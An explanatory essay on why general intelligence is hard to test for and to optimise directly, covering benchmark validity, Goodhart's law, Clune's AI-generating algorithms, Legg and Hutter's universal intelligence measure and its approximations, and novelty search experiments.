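# Why general intelligence is hard to test for and hard to optimise for directly

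## General intelligence, benchmarks and the two claims

General intelligence is the ability to do well, or to learn to do well, across a very wide range of tasks. Someone who moves abroad for a job uses it to learn the bus routes, much of the language, the office software and the local recycling rules within a year. Psychologists have tested for this ability in people since the start of the twentieth century, when Alfred Binet and Théodore Simon built a scale to identify Paris schoolchildren who needed extra help. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have wanted to build it into machines since the 1950s.

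Neither field agrees on a definition. Marvin Minsky, an early AI researcher, described the aim of AI in 1968 as making machines that perform tasks which would require intelligence if humans did them. John McCarthy, who coined the name "artificial intelligence", emphasised tasks that a machine has never encountered and that nobody has prepared it for. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) contrasts these two descriptions, and much of the disagreement over testing arises because testers have different ones in mind.

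A benchmark, the usual tool for comparing AI systems, is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule. A written driving test is a benchmark if every candidate gets the same questions and the same pass mark. Developers use a benchmark to grade a finished system and an objective function to produce one. The objective function is the number that a training or search process is designed to raise or lower, such as the travel time that a route planner minimises. A developer can use the benchmark score as the objective function, or choose data and methods with that score in mind.

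Critics of this way of working make two claims. The first is that no benchmark score shows how much general intelligence a system has. The second is that training a system to raise such a score is a poor way to produce general intelligence. The second claim could be true even if the first were false, since a test might measure general intelligence perfectly and still be useless as a training target. Many of these critics would prefer open-ended learning, which keeps adding new abilities without a preset end point. A child who learns to read, follows recipes because she can read, and then wants to know why dough rises is learning this way, unlike a pupil cramming for one exam.

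### What a score is evidence of

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. Roitblat (2025), in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, gives the example of using an English vocabulary test to measure the intelligence of a child who grew up speaking Spanish. The test lacks construct validity for this purpose because it reliably measures the child's English vocabulary, not their intelligence.

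For *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues had 29 specialists review 445 papers from six leading conferences, each introducing a benchmark for language models, the programs behind chatbots. Of these papers, 78% defined what they meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, so about three benchmarks in five rested on a disputed definition or none. Only 53% of the papers offered any evidence that the score reflected the ability in question, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results. One of the review's examples is AIME, a mathematics exam that students sit without a calculator. The examiners pick numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score is poor evidence of how well it would solve the same problems with large numbers.

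These percentages are rough. On 46 papers that two people coded independently, agreement averaged 0.52, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The percentages also don't justify the conclusion in *The Benchmark Trap* (2026), which cites the review and holds that many benchmarks are largely useless. The review found that in close to half the cases nobody had tried to show that the benchmark was valid, but such a benchmark may still be valid.

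Validity can also decline with use. Goodhart's law holds that a measure which becomes a target tends to stop being a good measure. If a call centre pays its staff by the number of calls they close, they will soon cut calls short, and many customers will have to ring back. The economist Charles Goodhart made the original observation about central banks in 1975. Several had adopted a monetary quantity as a target because it had tracked inflation, and in most cases the relationship then broke down. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) points out that machine learning is inherently exposed to the law, because training a model means pushing a number in one direction. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) lists the ways in which the link between benchmark scores and ability weakens: training on public data that includes the test items, reporting only the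 flattering results, and tuning a model to the tastes of the people who rate it.

Goodhart's law is a tendency, and there is some mathematics on when it holds. Let G be the true goal, M the measure, and M − G the discrepancy. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) studies how the correlation between M and G changes as optimisation pushes M towards extreme values. It proves that the outcome depends on the tail of the discrepancy's distribution, meaning how often very large discrepancies occur. A very high M can still indicate a high G if very large discrepancies are extremely rare, but if the tail is long, the highest values of M tend to come from unusually large discrepancies and carry little information about G. The paper distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which further optimisation does nothing for the goal, from a strong form, in which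 it harms the goal.

Earlier proofs assumed that the goal and the discrepancy vary independently, which is seldom true in practice. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop that assumption and find that the dependence does not change the nature of the effect when both quantities have light tails. When the discrepancy is heavy-tailed, they give an example of outright over-optimisation. On a benchmark, the dangerous kind of discrepancy occurs when a model has memorised the answer key, because it gets full marks without having any of the ability being tested.

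### Skill and the ability to acquire skills

Even if a test hasn't leaked, a good score on it shows skill at a task, which is different from the ability to learn new skills. In people the two go together. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong player must have learned it and could probably have learned much else. Chollet argues that this inference fails for machines because developers can give them skill by other means. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, won by searching through possible moves with knowledge that its engineers had put in. Neither the program nor what the engineers learned from building it was much use beyond similar board games.

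A system can also gain skill from training data without becoming more general. Chollet illustrates this with a lookup table that stores situations, each paired with a good action, and responds to any new situation with the action stored for the most similar one. Given unlimited examples, the table could master any video game without getting better at coping with anything else. The closest real case in his paper is OpenAI Five, which trained on 45,000 years of play at the video game Dota 2. It beat top human players in a version of the game restricted to 16 of its more than 100 characters. Once the public could play against it, players well below champion level found reliable ways to win within days.

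A score on a fixed set of tasks, by itself, shows only skill at those tasks. *Why machines will still not rule the world* argues in statistical terms that a fixed test is a sample from a fixed distribution, so a low error on it cannot show how a system will perform when the distribution changes.

Broadening the test works for people but is less reliable for machines. Chollet compares general intelligence with physical fitness. We would expect people's results across a battery of events (a sprint, a marathon, swimming, sit-ups) to correlate, and what the results have in common is a fair measure of each person's fitness. But that correlation depends on how human bodies work. A motorcycle would win both races but could not swim. Developers can also prepare a machine for each task on a long list if they know the list in advance. Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in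 the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, object on similar grounds to presenting a few influential benchmarks as broad measures of progress.

Roitblat argues that passing a test does not show how a system passed it, so inferring general intelligence from success commits the fallacy of affirming the consequent. This is correct as deduction, but it would equally rule out drawing any conclusion from a human exam. Evidence usually works by making rival explanations less likely, and a tester can do that. If neither the system nor its developers have seen a task before, success is less likely to come from memory or purpose-built tricks and more likely to come from learning. This is why held-out tasks, which the tester keeps out of training, are important. Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills depends on them.

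### Clune's argument against aiming at intelligence directly

*AI-GAs* (Clune, 2019) argues against training systems to score well on such a test, even if one existed and measured the right thing. The title stands for AI-generating algorithms, programs that would work out for themselves how to produce general AI, including by inventing the environments in which learning takes place. Such a program needs a way to choose between environments. The direct approach would be to define intelligence and optimise the environments to make learners more and more intelligent. Clune calls this unrealistic, and orders his reasons so that the later ones hold even if the earlier ones fail.

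Optimising for general intelligence directly would require defining intelligence and then finding a way to measure it. Clune gives these two premises little more than a sentence, saying that both problems have eluded scientists and philosophers for centuries. He declines to define the term himself, beyond AI roughly as smart as humans or smarter. These premises are the weaker part of the case, because researchers can choose a definition and optimise for it without a consensus. Chollet, writing in the same year, offered a definition explicitly as an objective to guide research.

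Clune then assumes for the sake of argument that general intelligence can be measured, and argues that the measure would almost certainly be sparse. A sparse objective gives almost every early candidate the same score, so there is no basis for choosing between them. He borrows his example from *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*, in which the computer scientists Stanley and Lehman argue against pursuing ambitious goals by measured improvement. In the example, a breeder tries to produce human-level intelligence by starting with bacteria and keeping the strains that do best on IQ tests. Every strain scores zero, so the breeder has no reason to keep one over another. This is still true a million generations later, because scores only start to differ once something has the intelligence of a human child. An IQ test may be entirely valid for people and still be useless for guiding a search that starts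 with bacteria.

That qualification matters more than Clune's presentation suggests, because how sparse a measure is depends on where the learner starts. An IQ test ranks schoolchildren quite well but cannot rank bacteria. Clune accepts this and allows for what he calls the target-task approach, in which a program generates training towards one predefined goal. He expects it to be useful when little is left to learn. So the argument from sparseness weakens as systems improve, and it has little force for a system that already scores somewhere in the middle of a test.

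Deception, which Clune considers the worse problem, does not fade in this way. An objective is deceptive when improving on it leads the search away from the goal and into a dead end. The score varies, and the search follows it upward until every further step would lower it, still short of the goal. Clune's example is the microwave oven. A patron who wanted one before it existed, and who rewarded engineers for devices that heated food faster, would have backed the wrong people, because the technology came from work on radar, which had nothing to do with cooking. Radar was a stepping stone, an intermediate result that leads to the goal without resembling it or scoring well on its measure.

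A puzzle that Roitblat discusses for another purpose shows the same trap. Two opposite corners, both red, are removed from a chequered board of 64 squares, and the solver tries to cover the remaining 62 squares with 31 dominoes. This is impossible, because each domino covers one red and one black square, and the board now has 30 red squares and 32 black. The number of dominoes placed seems a reasonable score, and a patient solver can place 30, or about 97% of them. But that score gives no credit for seeing why the puzzle is impossible, and placing more dominoes doesn't bring the solver any closer to seeing it.

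The microwave is limited evidence because it is a single case, reconstructed from a known success, and we can't check what would have happened if somebody had funded research into faster ovens. Researchers have also reached some goals by aiming at them. Chollet credits shared benchmarks with much of the progress in AI, and names the ImageNet competition in image recognition and the DARPA Grand Challenge for self-driving vehicles. These cases are compatible with Clune's argument because both goals were narrow and not too far off at the time. The better evidence for deception comes from experiments. Stanley and Lehman found search problems that a program solved by looking only for new behaviour, a method they called novelty search, when a program that followed the objective got stuck.

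Chollet and Clune both warn that optimising for any single metric invites shortcuts in whatever the metric leaves out. But Chollet concludes that whoever wants general AI must "optimize directly for flexibility and generality", which Clune calls unrealistic. Their main disagreement is over whether a measure of generality can give a usable and accurate signal at intermediate stages, or only at the end.

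Clune proposes to do without a measure of general intelligence. A program would generate an ever larger set of challenging environments along with agents that solve them, and he expects general intelligence to emerge eventually as the solution to one or more of these environments. His model is biological evolution, in which gazelles create a niche for cheetahs, and cheetahs for the microorganisms that live inside them. This process produced the human mind, although that was never its goal. Evolution shows that such a process can work, but it is a single success that took an enormous amount of computation, and Clune presents the search for a more efficient version as an open scientific question. He deals with testing only briefly, saying that the approach needs no definition of general AI because "we will know it when we see it".

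One objection is that this only postpones the test, because someone still has to judge the agents by some standard. Chollet complains that the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation, leaves the question to unreliable human judges who have no clear definition or protocol. Clune's observer is in the same position. People also have a poor record of recognising intelligence. Chollet notes how reluctantly they have granted it to octopuses, great apes and humans of other cultures. Clune expects his algorithms to produce minds and cultures alien to ours, and a casual observer would be least reliable at judging those.

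Postponing the test still helps, because a test at the end need only recognise a good candidate, whereas one that guides the search must rank thousands of poor candidates correctly. An IQ test can't rank bacteria, but it might work well enough as a final test. However, Clune cannot postpone choosing the rule by which the program keeps some environments and discards others, and he calls this choice one of the key questions for his research programme. Any such rule is a kind of objective function, and if a poor one lets the program produce trivial variations for ever, the observer at the end will have no good candidate to recognise.

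If Clune's argument is right, a search that optimises a score for a distant goal should stall at a low level, and a search that collects stepping stones without regard to the goal should sometimes get further. Direct optimisation should work when the learner is already close to the goal. Programs that keep generating new environments should produce agents with increasingly broad abilities. It would be evidence against the argument if a system trained directly on a measure of general ability kept improving from a low start and also did well on tasks outside the measure. If a system became broadly able through some other kind of fixed objective, that would not contradict Clune's premises about measures of intelligence, but it would undercut his conclusion that ambitious goals call for open-ended search.

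### Goertzel and Wigmore on partial progress

Clune needs a judgement only when general intelligence has arrived. Funders, sceptics and researchers would like to know much sooner whether a project is halfway there. Goertzel and Wigmore (2011), in *Why is evaluating partial progress toward human-level AGI so hard?*, suggest that there may be no way to tell. (AGI is artificial general intelligence. Goertzel was then developing OpenCog, a system meant to reach it by combining several kinds of memory and learning.) They observe that researchers broadly agree that some final tests make sense, such as sending a robot through university and grading it as a student, but have no similar agreement on any test of being 25% or 50% of the way there. For each proposed test, such as making coffee in a stranger's kitchen or answering questions about a story, some researchers are sure that only a system well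 advanced towards general intelligence could pass, while others are sure that a narrow program could pass using tricks.

Goertzel and Wigmore's explanation has two parts. The first, the cognitive synergy hypothesis, states that human-level intelligence depends on several components working together. Suppose it takes ten. A system with all ten has human-level ability, one with eight is badly impaired, and one with six or seven may be able to do almost nothing. These numbers are only illustrative, and the post states that nobody has such a list. Synergy alone would not make partial progress impossible to test for, since a patient tester could still see a system improve as it went from seven components to eight. Goertzel and Wigmore therefore add a stronger supposition: for any given task, some method is much simpler than any six of the ten components and also works better than those six. They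 find this plausible because a component that must cooperate with nine others needs more internal flexibility than one designed to work alone, and is harder to build. They call the combination tricky cognitive synergy, using "tricky" for any high-level property that depends sensitively on the details of how a system is built.

If both parts hold, a narrow program will beat a half-finished general system on any test and be easier to build. A low score therefore cannot show that a project is taking the wrong approach to general intelligence, and a high score more likely belongs to a narrow program that makes no progress towards it.

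Readers of the post objected that one should then use many tests at once, or have a machine generate them endlessly. Goertzel answered that somebody must decide how much each test counts, and that different weightings will rank different systems first. This is true when systems have mixed results, but a system that beats the others on every test will come first under any weighting. Another commenter, Richard Loosemore, proposed judging a system by its history of learning. A robot that makes coffee would impress him only if the same robot had visibly learned its earlier skills too. Goertzel replied that a developer could fake this by programming the finished abilities in advance and revealing them gradually. But the developer would have to know the curriculum, so it would be hard to fool a tester who chose the lessons as he went along.

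Adams, Arel and colleagues (2012), a group of twelve that included Goertzel, were no more optimistic about partial measures the following year. In their roadmap, *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence*, they judged a comprehensive, fine-grained measurement of AGI "practically impossible" because human intelligence is too heterogeneous. They also declined to put the competencies in order, because rival approaches pursue them in different sequences, and without an agreed order it is hard to define a halfway point. They still proposed milestones, including learning video games unknown to the developers and passing the coffee test, which Goertzel and Wigmore had listed as open to gaming.

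Goertzel and Wigmore's theory awkwardly excuses their own project from producing results, and they openly conclude in the post that researchers should not worry much about a lack of impressive intermediate demonstrations. They anticipate suspicion about this and say that they would celebrate a working measure. They also call their arguments qualitative and state that they have proved nothing.

The hypothesis is still specific enough to be proved wrong. It predicts that a system on its way to general intelligence will do badly at nearly everything until most of its parts are in place, and will then improve abruptly. It also predicts that at every stage before that, a simpler program built for any particular test will beat the system on that test. There would be strong evidence against both predictions if a single system's scores rose steadily across many unrelated tests as its developers extended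 it, and it overtook specialised programs at their own tasks along the way.

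## Legg and Hutter's universal measure of intelligence

When readers suggested combining many tests, Goertzel answered that somebody must decide how much each one counts. Legg and Hutter had already proposed a formula for this in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). Their measure includes every task that a computer could set, so developers have no short list to prepare for. It weights the tasks by a mathematical rule meant to favour no culture or species.

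Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, both later senior researchers at Google DeepMind, surveyed some 70 informal definitions of intelligence by psychologists and AI researchers. They condensed these into a single definition of intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their universal measure expresses each part of that definition mathematically.

### The formula term by term

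An agent is anything that chooses actions, and an environment is whatever responds to them. In each cycle the agent acts, and the environment sends back an observation and a numerical reward. The agent's goal is always to collect as much reward as it can. Legg and Hutter chose rewards because a tester can't assume that a machine understands instructions, just as a dog trainer can't assume that a dog does. In one of their examples, two coins are tossed and the player earns a dollar for guessing the number of heads. With fair coins the best guess is always one. If the coins are biased, a good agent will notice after a while and change its guess.

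The universal intelligence of an agent π, written Υ(π), is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all computable environments μ.

V(π, μ) is the expected total reward of the agent π in the environment μ. The definition includes only environments whose total reward cannot exceed 1, which keeps the sum finite. "Computable" means that a program could calculate how the environment behaves, including the odds of any chance events. There are infinitely many computable environments, such as coin games and chess.

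K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment μ, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it, while a random string of the same length almost certainly needs a program about as long as the string itself. Each additional bit halves the weight 2^(−K(μ)), so an environment whose shortest program is 10 bits long counts about a thousand times as much as one whose shortest program is 20 bits long.

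Some environments have to count more than others, because equal weights for infinitely many environments would not add up to a finite total. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation of the data. IQ tests reward the same preference. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, most people answer 10, and the examiner marks this correct, although the polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits the four numbers and gives 58 as the fifth. An agent that expects simple patterns will do well on average if simple environments carry most of the weight.

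Giving simpler environments more weight is the most disputable step in the definition. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging decisions across a wide range of environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. The razor is a rule for choosing between explanations of the same data, and it does not follow that competence in a simple environment is worth more than competence in a complicated one. The weights also do not order environments by difficulty. An environment that gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does is very easy, however complicated it is otherwise.

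The formula ranks some familiar agents sensibly. Deep Blue gets a high reward at chess, but chess is only one environment with a fairly small weight, and Deep Blue can do nothing in the others. A crude learner that records which action tends to bring reward after each observation scores higher, because it can exploit simple regularities in almost any environment. Its score rises further if it remembers two steps instead of one, and again if it also plans two steps ahead.

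AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined some years earlier, gets the maximum score by construction, because it plans with the same weights that the measure uses. At every step, it considers all computable environments that fit its observations so far, gives each a prior weight of 2^(−K(μ)), and picks the action with the highest expected future reward. Nobody can build AIXI, because it would have to compute K, which no algorithm can do.

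### Two obstacles

No program can calculate K for every environment. Proving that a program is the shortest one for its environment means checking that no shorter program does the same job. Some of those shorter programs run for a very long time, and there is no general method for telling which of them will ever stop. Legg and Hutter accept this and say that they offer a definition, not a test. They compare it with the definition of a random sequence as one without any regularity. Nobody can check a sequence for every possible regularity, but statisticians check for a great many and find the definition useful. The comparison is fair, and if K were the only problem, a tester could use approximations. In *Measuring Intelligence through Games*, Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber (2011) suggest changing the definition's weighting to the Speed Prior, which also takes a program's running time into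 account.

The other obstacle is harder to approximate away. The length of a program depends on the language it is written in, and the definition doesn't say which language to use. Suppose there are only two environments, a maze and a card game. Agent A earns 1 in the maze and 0 in the card game, and agent B earns 0 in the maze and 1 in the card game. In one language the shortest program for the maze is 1 bit long and the shortest for the card game is 3 bits. (Real programs are longer, but the arithmetic is the same.) The scores are then

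- A: 2^(−1) × 1 + 2^(−3) × 0 = 0.5
- B: 2^(−1) × 0 + 2^(−3) × 1 = 0.125

A second language has a built-in command for dealing cards, which swaps the two lengths. A now scores 0.125 and B scores 0.5, so their ranking has reversed although neither agent has changed.

Under the invariance theorem, changing the language alters K by at most a fixed number of bits, roughly the length of a program that translates one language into the other. Mathematicians therefore usually regard the choice of language as harmless, since a few bits hardly matter for a long file. In the universal measure, however, K is an exponent, so a shift of 2 bits changes a weight by a factor of 4. Legg and Hutter acknowledged that the relative intelligence of agents can change with the language, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent machines as long as the language was simple.

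*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows how large the effect can be. Leike and Hutter take any computable way of behaving, such as doing nothing, and construct a language that favours it. In this language a very short program describes a world that behaves normally while the agent does nothing, but gives zero reward for ever once it does anything else. An AIXI built on this language gives that world so much weight that it does nothing for as long as it expects even a small reward from doing nothing. It never discovers that acting would not end its rewards, because it would have to act to find out. If the favoured behaviour is bad enough, this AIXI scores close to the minimum on a measure that uses an ordinary language. Conversely, for any computable behaviour there is a language in which that behaviour scores almost the maximum.

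These proofs show that bad languages exist, and Leike and Hutter call the ones they construct unnatural. A tester would never pick one by accident, but excluding them requires a rule for what counts as natural, and nobody has found a satisfactory one. One could require a short translator between the chosen language and a trusted one, but someone would still have to choose the trusted one. A short translator in one direction is also not enough to exclude a bad language. If the threshold for a "small reward" is 0.001, programs in the ordinary language need only about 10 extra bits to run in the bad language, although translating the other way takes a longer program.

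In the same paper, Leike and Hutter also prove that no agent does at least as well as another in every computable environment and better in at least one. If a rival does better than an agent somewhere, the two must behave differently at some point, and there is an environment that gives the agent full reward from that point and the rival none. So when the tasks include every computable environment, which agent ranks higher always depends on the weights.

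### AIQ and the anytime test

Experiments can test whether ordinary languages cause trouble in practice. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, built a working test called the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient, or AIQ. They generate programs at random, bit by bit, which avoids having to calculate K. Each additional bit halves a program's chance of being generated, so the sampling itself gives shorter programs more weight. An agent's AIQ is its average reward over the sampled environments.

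The programs are written in BF, a minimal language with eight symbols, to which Legg and Veness added a command for random events. They discarded any program that needed more than 1,000 computing steps in a cycle. They ran each program twice, once with its rewards reversed, so that an agent acting at random would score zero. Most agents faced 10,000 sampled programs, in trials of up to 100,000 cycles. In the longest trials, the agents ranked in the expected order. From worst to best, they were the random agent, one that tracks only the average reward of each action, three versions of Q-learning (a standard method that learns the value of each action in each situation), and MC-AIXI, a computable approximation of AIXI. In shorter trials, MC-AIXI no longer ranked first because it learns slowly, while the others kept their order. The results stayed much the same when they changed the number of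 symbols or swapped the order in which the program outputs observation and reward.

This is a modest success, because the researchers already knew which agents ought to do better and the test confirmed that order. They tried only one language, with small variations, and call it one data point. The sampled environments were also odd. Almost 40% of the eligible programs had 10 symbols or fewer, and the very shortest produced nothing interesting, while many environments with programs of around 30 symbols seemed incomprehensible to the researchers. They suggest that a better language might have three-dimensional space and elementary physics built in, so that likely environments would resemble the real world, but someone would then have to decide what the real world mostly consists of.

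AIQ is stronger evidence against Clune's expectation that any measure of general intelligence would be sparse. It gives different scores to agents that are all very far from human ability, so it could guide a search from the start. Legg and Veness had this use in mind, and made it easy for a designer to test two versions of an agent on the same environments before deciding which to keep. The scores could still be deceptive. When Legg and Veness gave MC-AIXI a longer memory, its AIQ seemed to stop rising at a depth of 8, and they suspect that more memory might help only in trials longer than the 50,000 cycles they used. A designer who kept only changes that raised the score would have rejected memory beyond that depth.

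Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, had proposed a related test a year earlier for machines, people, animals and extraterrestrials. They call it an anytime test, after the computing term for a procedure that can be stopped at any moment and still give a usable answer, which improves the longer it runs. Their test also samples environments, and AIQ adopted its convention that random behaviour scores zero. Insa-Cabrera, working with both of them, then tried interactive tests on people and programs. According to Legg and Veness, the environments in these trials were small networks of 3, 6 or 9 states, with rewards and punishments moving through them along a fixed random path. People did no better than a simple form of Q-learning that keeps its estimates in a table.

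Legg and Hutter had wondered in 2007 whether people would score so highly on their measure, since much of the brain is specialised for human senses. The tie between people and the table learner more plausibly shows that this test has poor construct validity than that human intelligence is less general than we like to think, because the table learner cannot do most of what people do every day. Legg and Veness suspect that the random patterns suited algorithms better than people, and object that such small networks are a long way from the universal measure. Human tests fail in the opposite direction. *Analysis of first prototype universal intelligence tests* (2011) recounts that Sanghi and Dowe wrote simple programs in 2003 to take ordinary IQ tests, and that the programs scored about as well as people.

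### Measuring generality instead

One response to the difficulty of defining intelligence is to stop trying to measure it, as Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) recommend for language models in *On the Measure of a Model*. They find that models that score higher on ARC-AGI, the benchmark based on Chollet's rival definition, don't necessarily rank higher on LMArena, where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers. They propose that evaluators measure only generality, without assuming that intelligence is a real property behind the scores or that a fixed set of tasks can represent it.

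In their basic definition, a model's generality is its expected score on a task drawn from a probability distribution Q, where the score f(t) on task t is between 0 and 1. This has the same form as the universal measure. In the example of the maze and the card game, the weights 0.5 and 0.125 correspond to drawing the maze 80% of the time and the card game 20%. An agent that solves only the maze has a generality of 0.8, and one that solves only the card game has 0.2. Swapping the percentages would reverse the ranking. Q is at least stated explicitly, so people can argue about it, whereas in the universal measure the same choice is implicit in the programming language.

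Dhar and colleagues illustrate the advantage of generality with engineers who build sports robots. One engineer optimises a robot for handball and badminton only, and it fails at polo. Another optimises for all three sports and succeeds. But the second engineer knew that polo was in Q, so the example doesn't show how the robot would cope with a sport nobody had thought of. Dhar and colleagues also argue that testing on n independent tasks instead of one reduces the error of the estimate by a factor of about √n. Using more tasks does improve the estimate of the average over Q, but it doesn't help us choose Q.

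The paper says that a plain average "changes arbitrarily with the sampling of tasks", and offers a second measure based on difficulty. It plots a model's success rate against task difficulty, calculates how widely the successes spread along the difficulty scale, and defines generality as 1 divided by that spread. A model that solves every task up to difficulty 5 and none beyond it has a smaller spread, and so higher generality, than one that solves half the tasks at every level up to difficulty 10. An average doesn't show this difference, since two models with the same average may fail at quite different levels of difficulty.

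Taken alone, though, the second measure gives strange results. Suppose one model solves every task up to difficulty 1 and another solves every task up to difficulty 10, and both fail at everything harder. The paper's formula gives spreads of about 0.29 and 9.1, so the model that can do far less comes out about thirty times as general. The measure only makes sense alongside a figure for how much the model can do. It also needs a scale of difficulty. Dhar and colleagues tie difficulty to the resources a task requires, but long multiplication takes a person several minutes and a calculator almost no time. Even when everyone agrees on the order of the tasks, measuring difficulty in hours gives different spreads from measuring it in the logarithm of hours.

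Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, proposes reporting what a system can handle, such as the largest maze it reliably solves, instead of its average score. Adding a hundred easy mazes to the test would raise the average without changing this figure. This approach works well for a single ability when the tester understands how difficult the tasks are. But combining maze size with skill at translation or bookkeeping again requires weights, as does building a capability index for language models from several benchmarks. Bieger, Thórisson and colleagues, in *Evaluation of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence*, add that an average over tasks works only if the scores are on a common scale and the tester corrects for each task's size and complexity. They consider it futile to search for a single test, or even a standard set of tests, and want methods for building tests to suit a particular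 system and purpose.

The weights are easier to justify when the system has a particular purpose. A hospital that wants an assistant for its clerks can look up how often they book appointments, chase referrals and answer complaints, and use those frequencies as Q. No such record exists for "a very wide range of tasks", so two testers with equally reasonable weights can disagree about which system is more generally intelligent.

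## Novelty search and Picbreeder: goals reached by not aiming at them

A search that needed no measure of its goal would avoid the dispute over weights. The best experimental evidence for Clune's argument comes from such searches, many of them run by Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley. Their tasks, such as steering a simulated robot through a maze or drawing a grey picture of a skull, are tiny compared with general intelligence. But the experimenters know that a solution exists, and they can repeat the search dozens of times and, for the pictures, inspect every part of the result.

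### How novelty search works

*Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty* (Lehman and Stanley, 2008) introduced novelty search, a change to evolutionary algorithms. An evolutionary algorithm keeps a population of candidate solutions, scores each one, and produces the next generation by copying the best with small random changes (mutations). The score usually measures how close a candidate came to the goal. Novelty search instead scores each candidate by how much its behaviour differs from anything the search has produced so far, and leaves the rest of the algorithm unchanged.

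The researcher first has to decide how to describe behaviour in numbers. For a robot in a maze, Lehman and Stanley used the place where the robot is when its time runs out. The program runs each candidate, records its end point, and measures the distance from there to the end points of the rest of the population and of earlier candidates stored in an archive. The novelty ρ of a candidate x is its mean distance to the k nearest of these:

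ρ(x) = (1/k) × [dist(x, μ₁) + … + dist(x, μₖ)]

Here μ₁ to μₖ are the k nearest neighbours, and the researcher chooses k by trial and error. The candidates with the highest novelty become the parents of the next generation. Those above a set threshold also enter the archive, which makes the search less likely to revisit what it has already found.

Suppose the archive holds the end points (0,0), (1,0) and (0,2), k is 2, and we ignore the rest of the population. A robot that stops at (3,4) is 5 units from the first point, 4.47 from the second and 3.61 from the third. Its novelty is the average of the two smallest distances, about 4.04. A robot that stops at (1,1), close to all three points, scores only 1.21. Once the program has archived (3,4), the next robot to stop there scores 1.80, because one of its two nearest neighbours is now at distance zero. So no place keeps a high score for long,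 and the calculation never uses the position of the exit.

*Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) explains how novelty search can lead to useful results, using the example of a two-legged robot that has to learn to walk. At first every robot falls over. If the score is the distance covered, the winner is the robot that falls the farthest, and practising long falls doesn't lead to walking. Novelty search rewards any new way of falling. Once the search has used these up, a robot must stay upright for a while to do anything new. In 50 runs of each method, the robots from novelty search walked 4.04 metres on average, with a best of 13.7 metres, while those from the search for distance averaged 2.88 metres, with a best of 6.8 metres. The spread between runs was more than twice as large for novelty search.

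### Mazes, and the choice of what counts as behaviour

Deception is easiest to see in a maze, where the dead ends are visible on the map. Lehman and Stanley's robot has no map, only sensors for nearby walls and the general direction of the exit, and a small neural network turns the readings into steering and speed. Some dead ends lie close to the exit. If robots are scored by their distance from the exit, the population fills up with robots that drive into one of these dead ends and stay there, because getting out would mean moving away from the exit. In the harder of Lehman and Stanley's first two mazes, the search by distance succeeded in 3 of 40 runs and novelty search in 39 of 40.

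They had designed that maze to be deceptive, so the result shows that novelty search can win but not how often. So they had a program generate 360 mazes by dividing an empty space with randomly placed walls. In each maze they ran three methods ten times each, choosing parents by distance to the exit, by novelty, or at random. Novelty search solved significantly more mazes than either of the others. The random runs rule out the explanation that novelty search does well merely by wandering about. But its success rate also fell as the mazes became harder, and hardly any maze with a shortest route of more than 80 steps was solved reliably by any method. Lehman and Stanley suggest that beyond some level of difficulty it may be futile to seek one particular goal from scratch, whatever the method.

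Some critics reply that novelty is just another objective. It is an objective function. But Lehman and Stanley answer that an objective normally describes a region the search should reach, whereas novelty favours no region and changes as the archive grows. Clune's argument relies only on this narrower sense of "objective", because he objects to scores for the final goal.

The choice of description is a more serious problem. The program describes each robot by where it stops, and the exit is one of those places. A walled maze has a limited number of places to stop, so a search that spreads out over all of them will probably reach the exit. If Lehman and Stanley had described each robot by the number of turns it made, the search could have kept finding new numbers of turns without leaving the first corridor. They knew that position mattered in a maze, and they put that knowledge into the description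 instead of the score. In another experiment, novelty search still solved mazes consistently when the description was 400 numbers covering nearly every point on the robot's path. The description therefore need not be as compact as a single stopping place, but it still consisted of positions in the maze. Nobody knows what the equivalent of a position would be for general intelligence.

Woolley and Stanley (2013), in *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution*, call describing behaviour the most challenging part of novelty search and acknowledge that the method gets lost in very large or unrestricted spaces. For example, a picture can differ from all earlier pictures in endless ways, but nearly all of the results look like television static. Their remedy was to have a person pick out promising behaviours on a screen. The person can then ask the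 program for novel descendants of those behaviours. On Lehman and Stanley's mazes, this was three to four times as fast as novelty search alone, and eight to ten times as fast by the clock, even though the program had to wait for the person. The system also allowed short bursts of ordinary optimisation, so this was not a pure test of searching without an objective, but a few human hunches about which novelties were worth pursuing still made a large difference.

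Clune does not rely on novelty alone either, since he also wants the new environments to be challenging and solvable.

### Picbreeder

On the website Picbreeder, which ran from about 2008 to 2016, people made all the decisions about what to pursue. Secretan, Beato and colleagues describe the process in *Picbreeder* (2011). A visitor selected the images they liked from a set of 15, and the site bred 15 new ones from these by mutation and crossing. After some rounds, the visitor could publish an image, and anyone else could then "branch" it, or continue breeding from it. People usually tire of such programs after 10 to 20 generations, but with branching, a chain of users could continue a line for hundreds. One landscape took 40 generations to breed from a random start, and a user who branched it bred a different landscape in 14 more.

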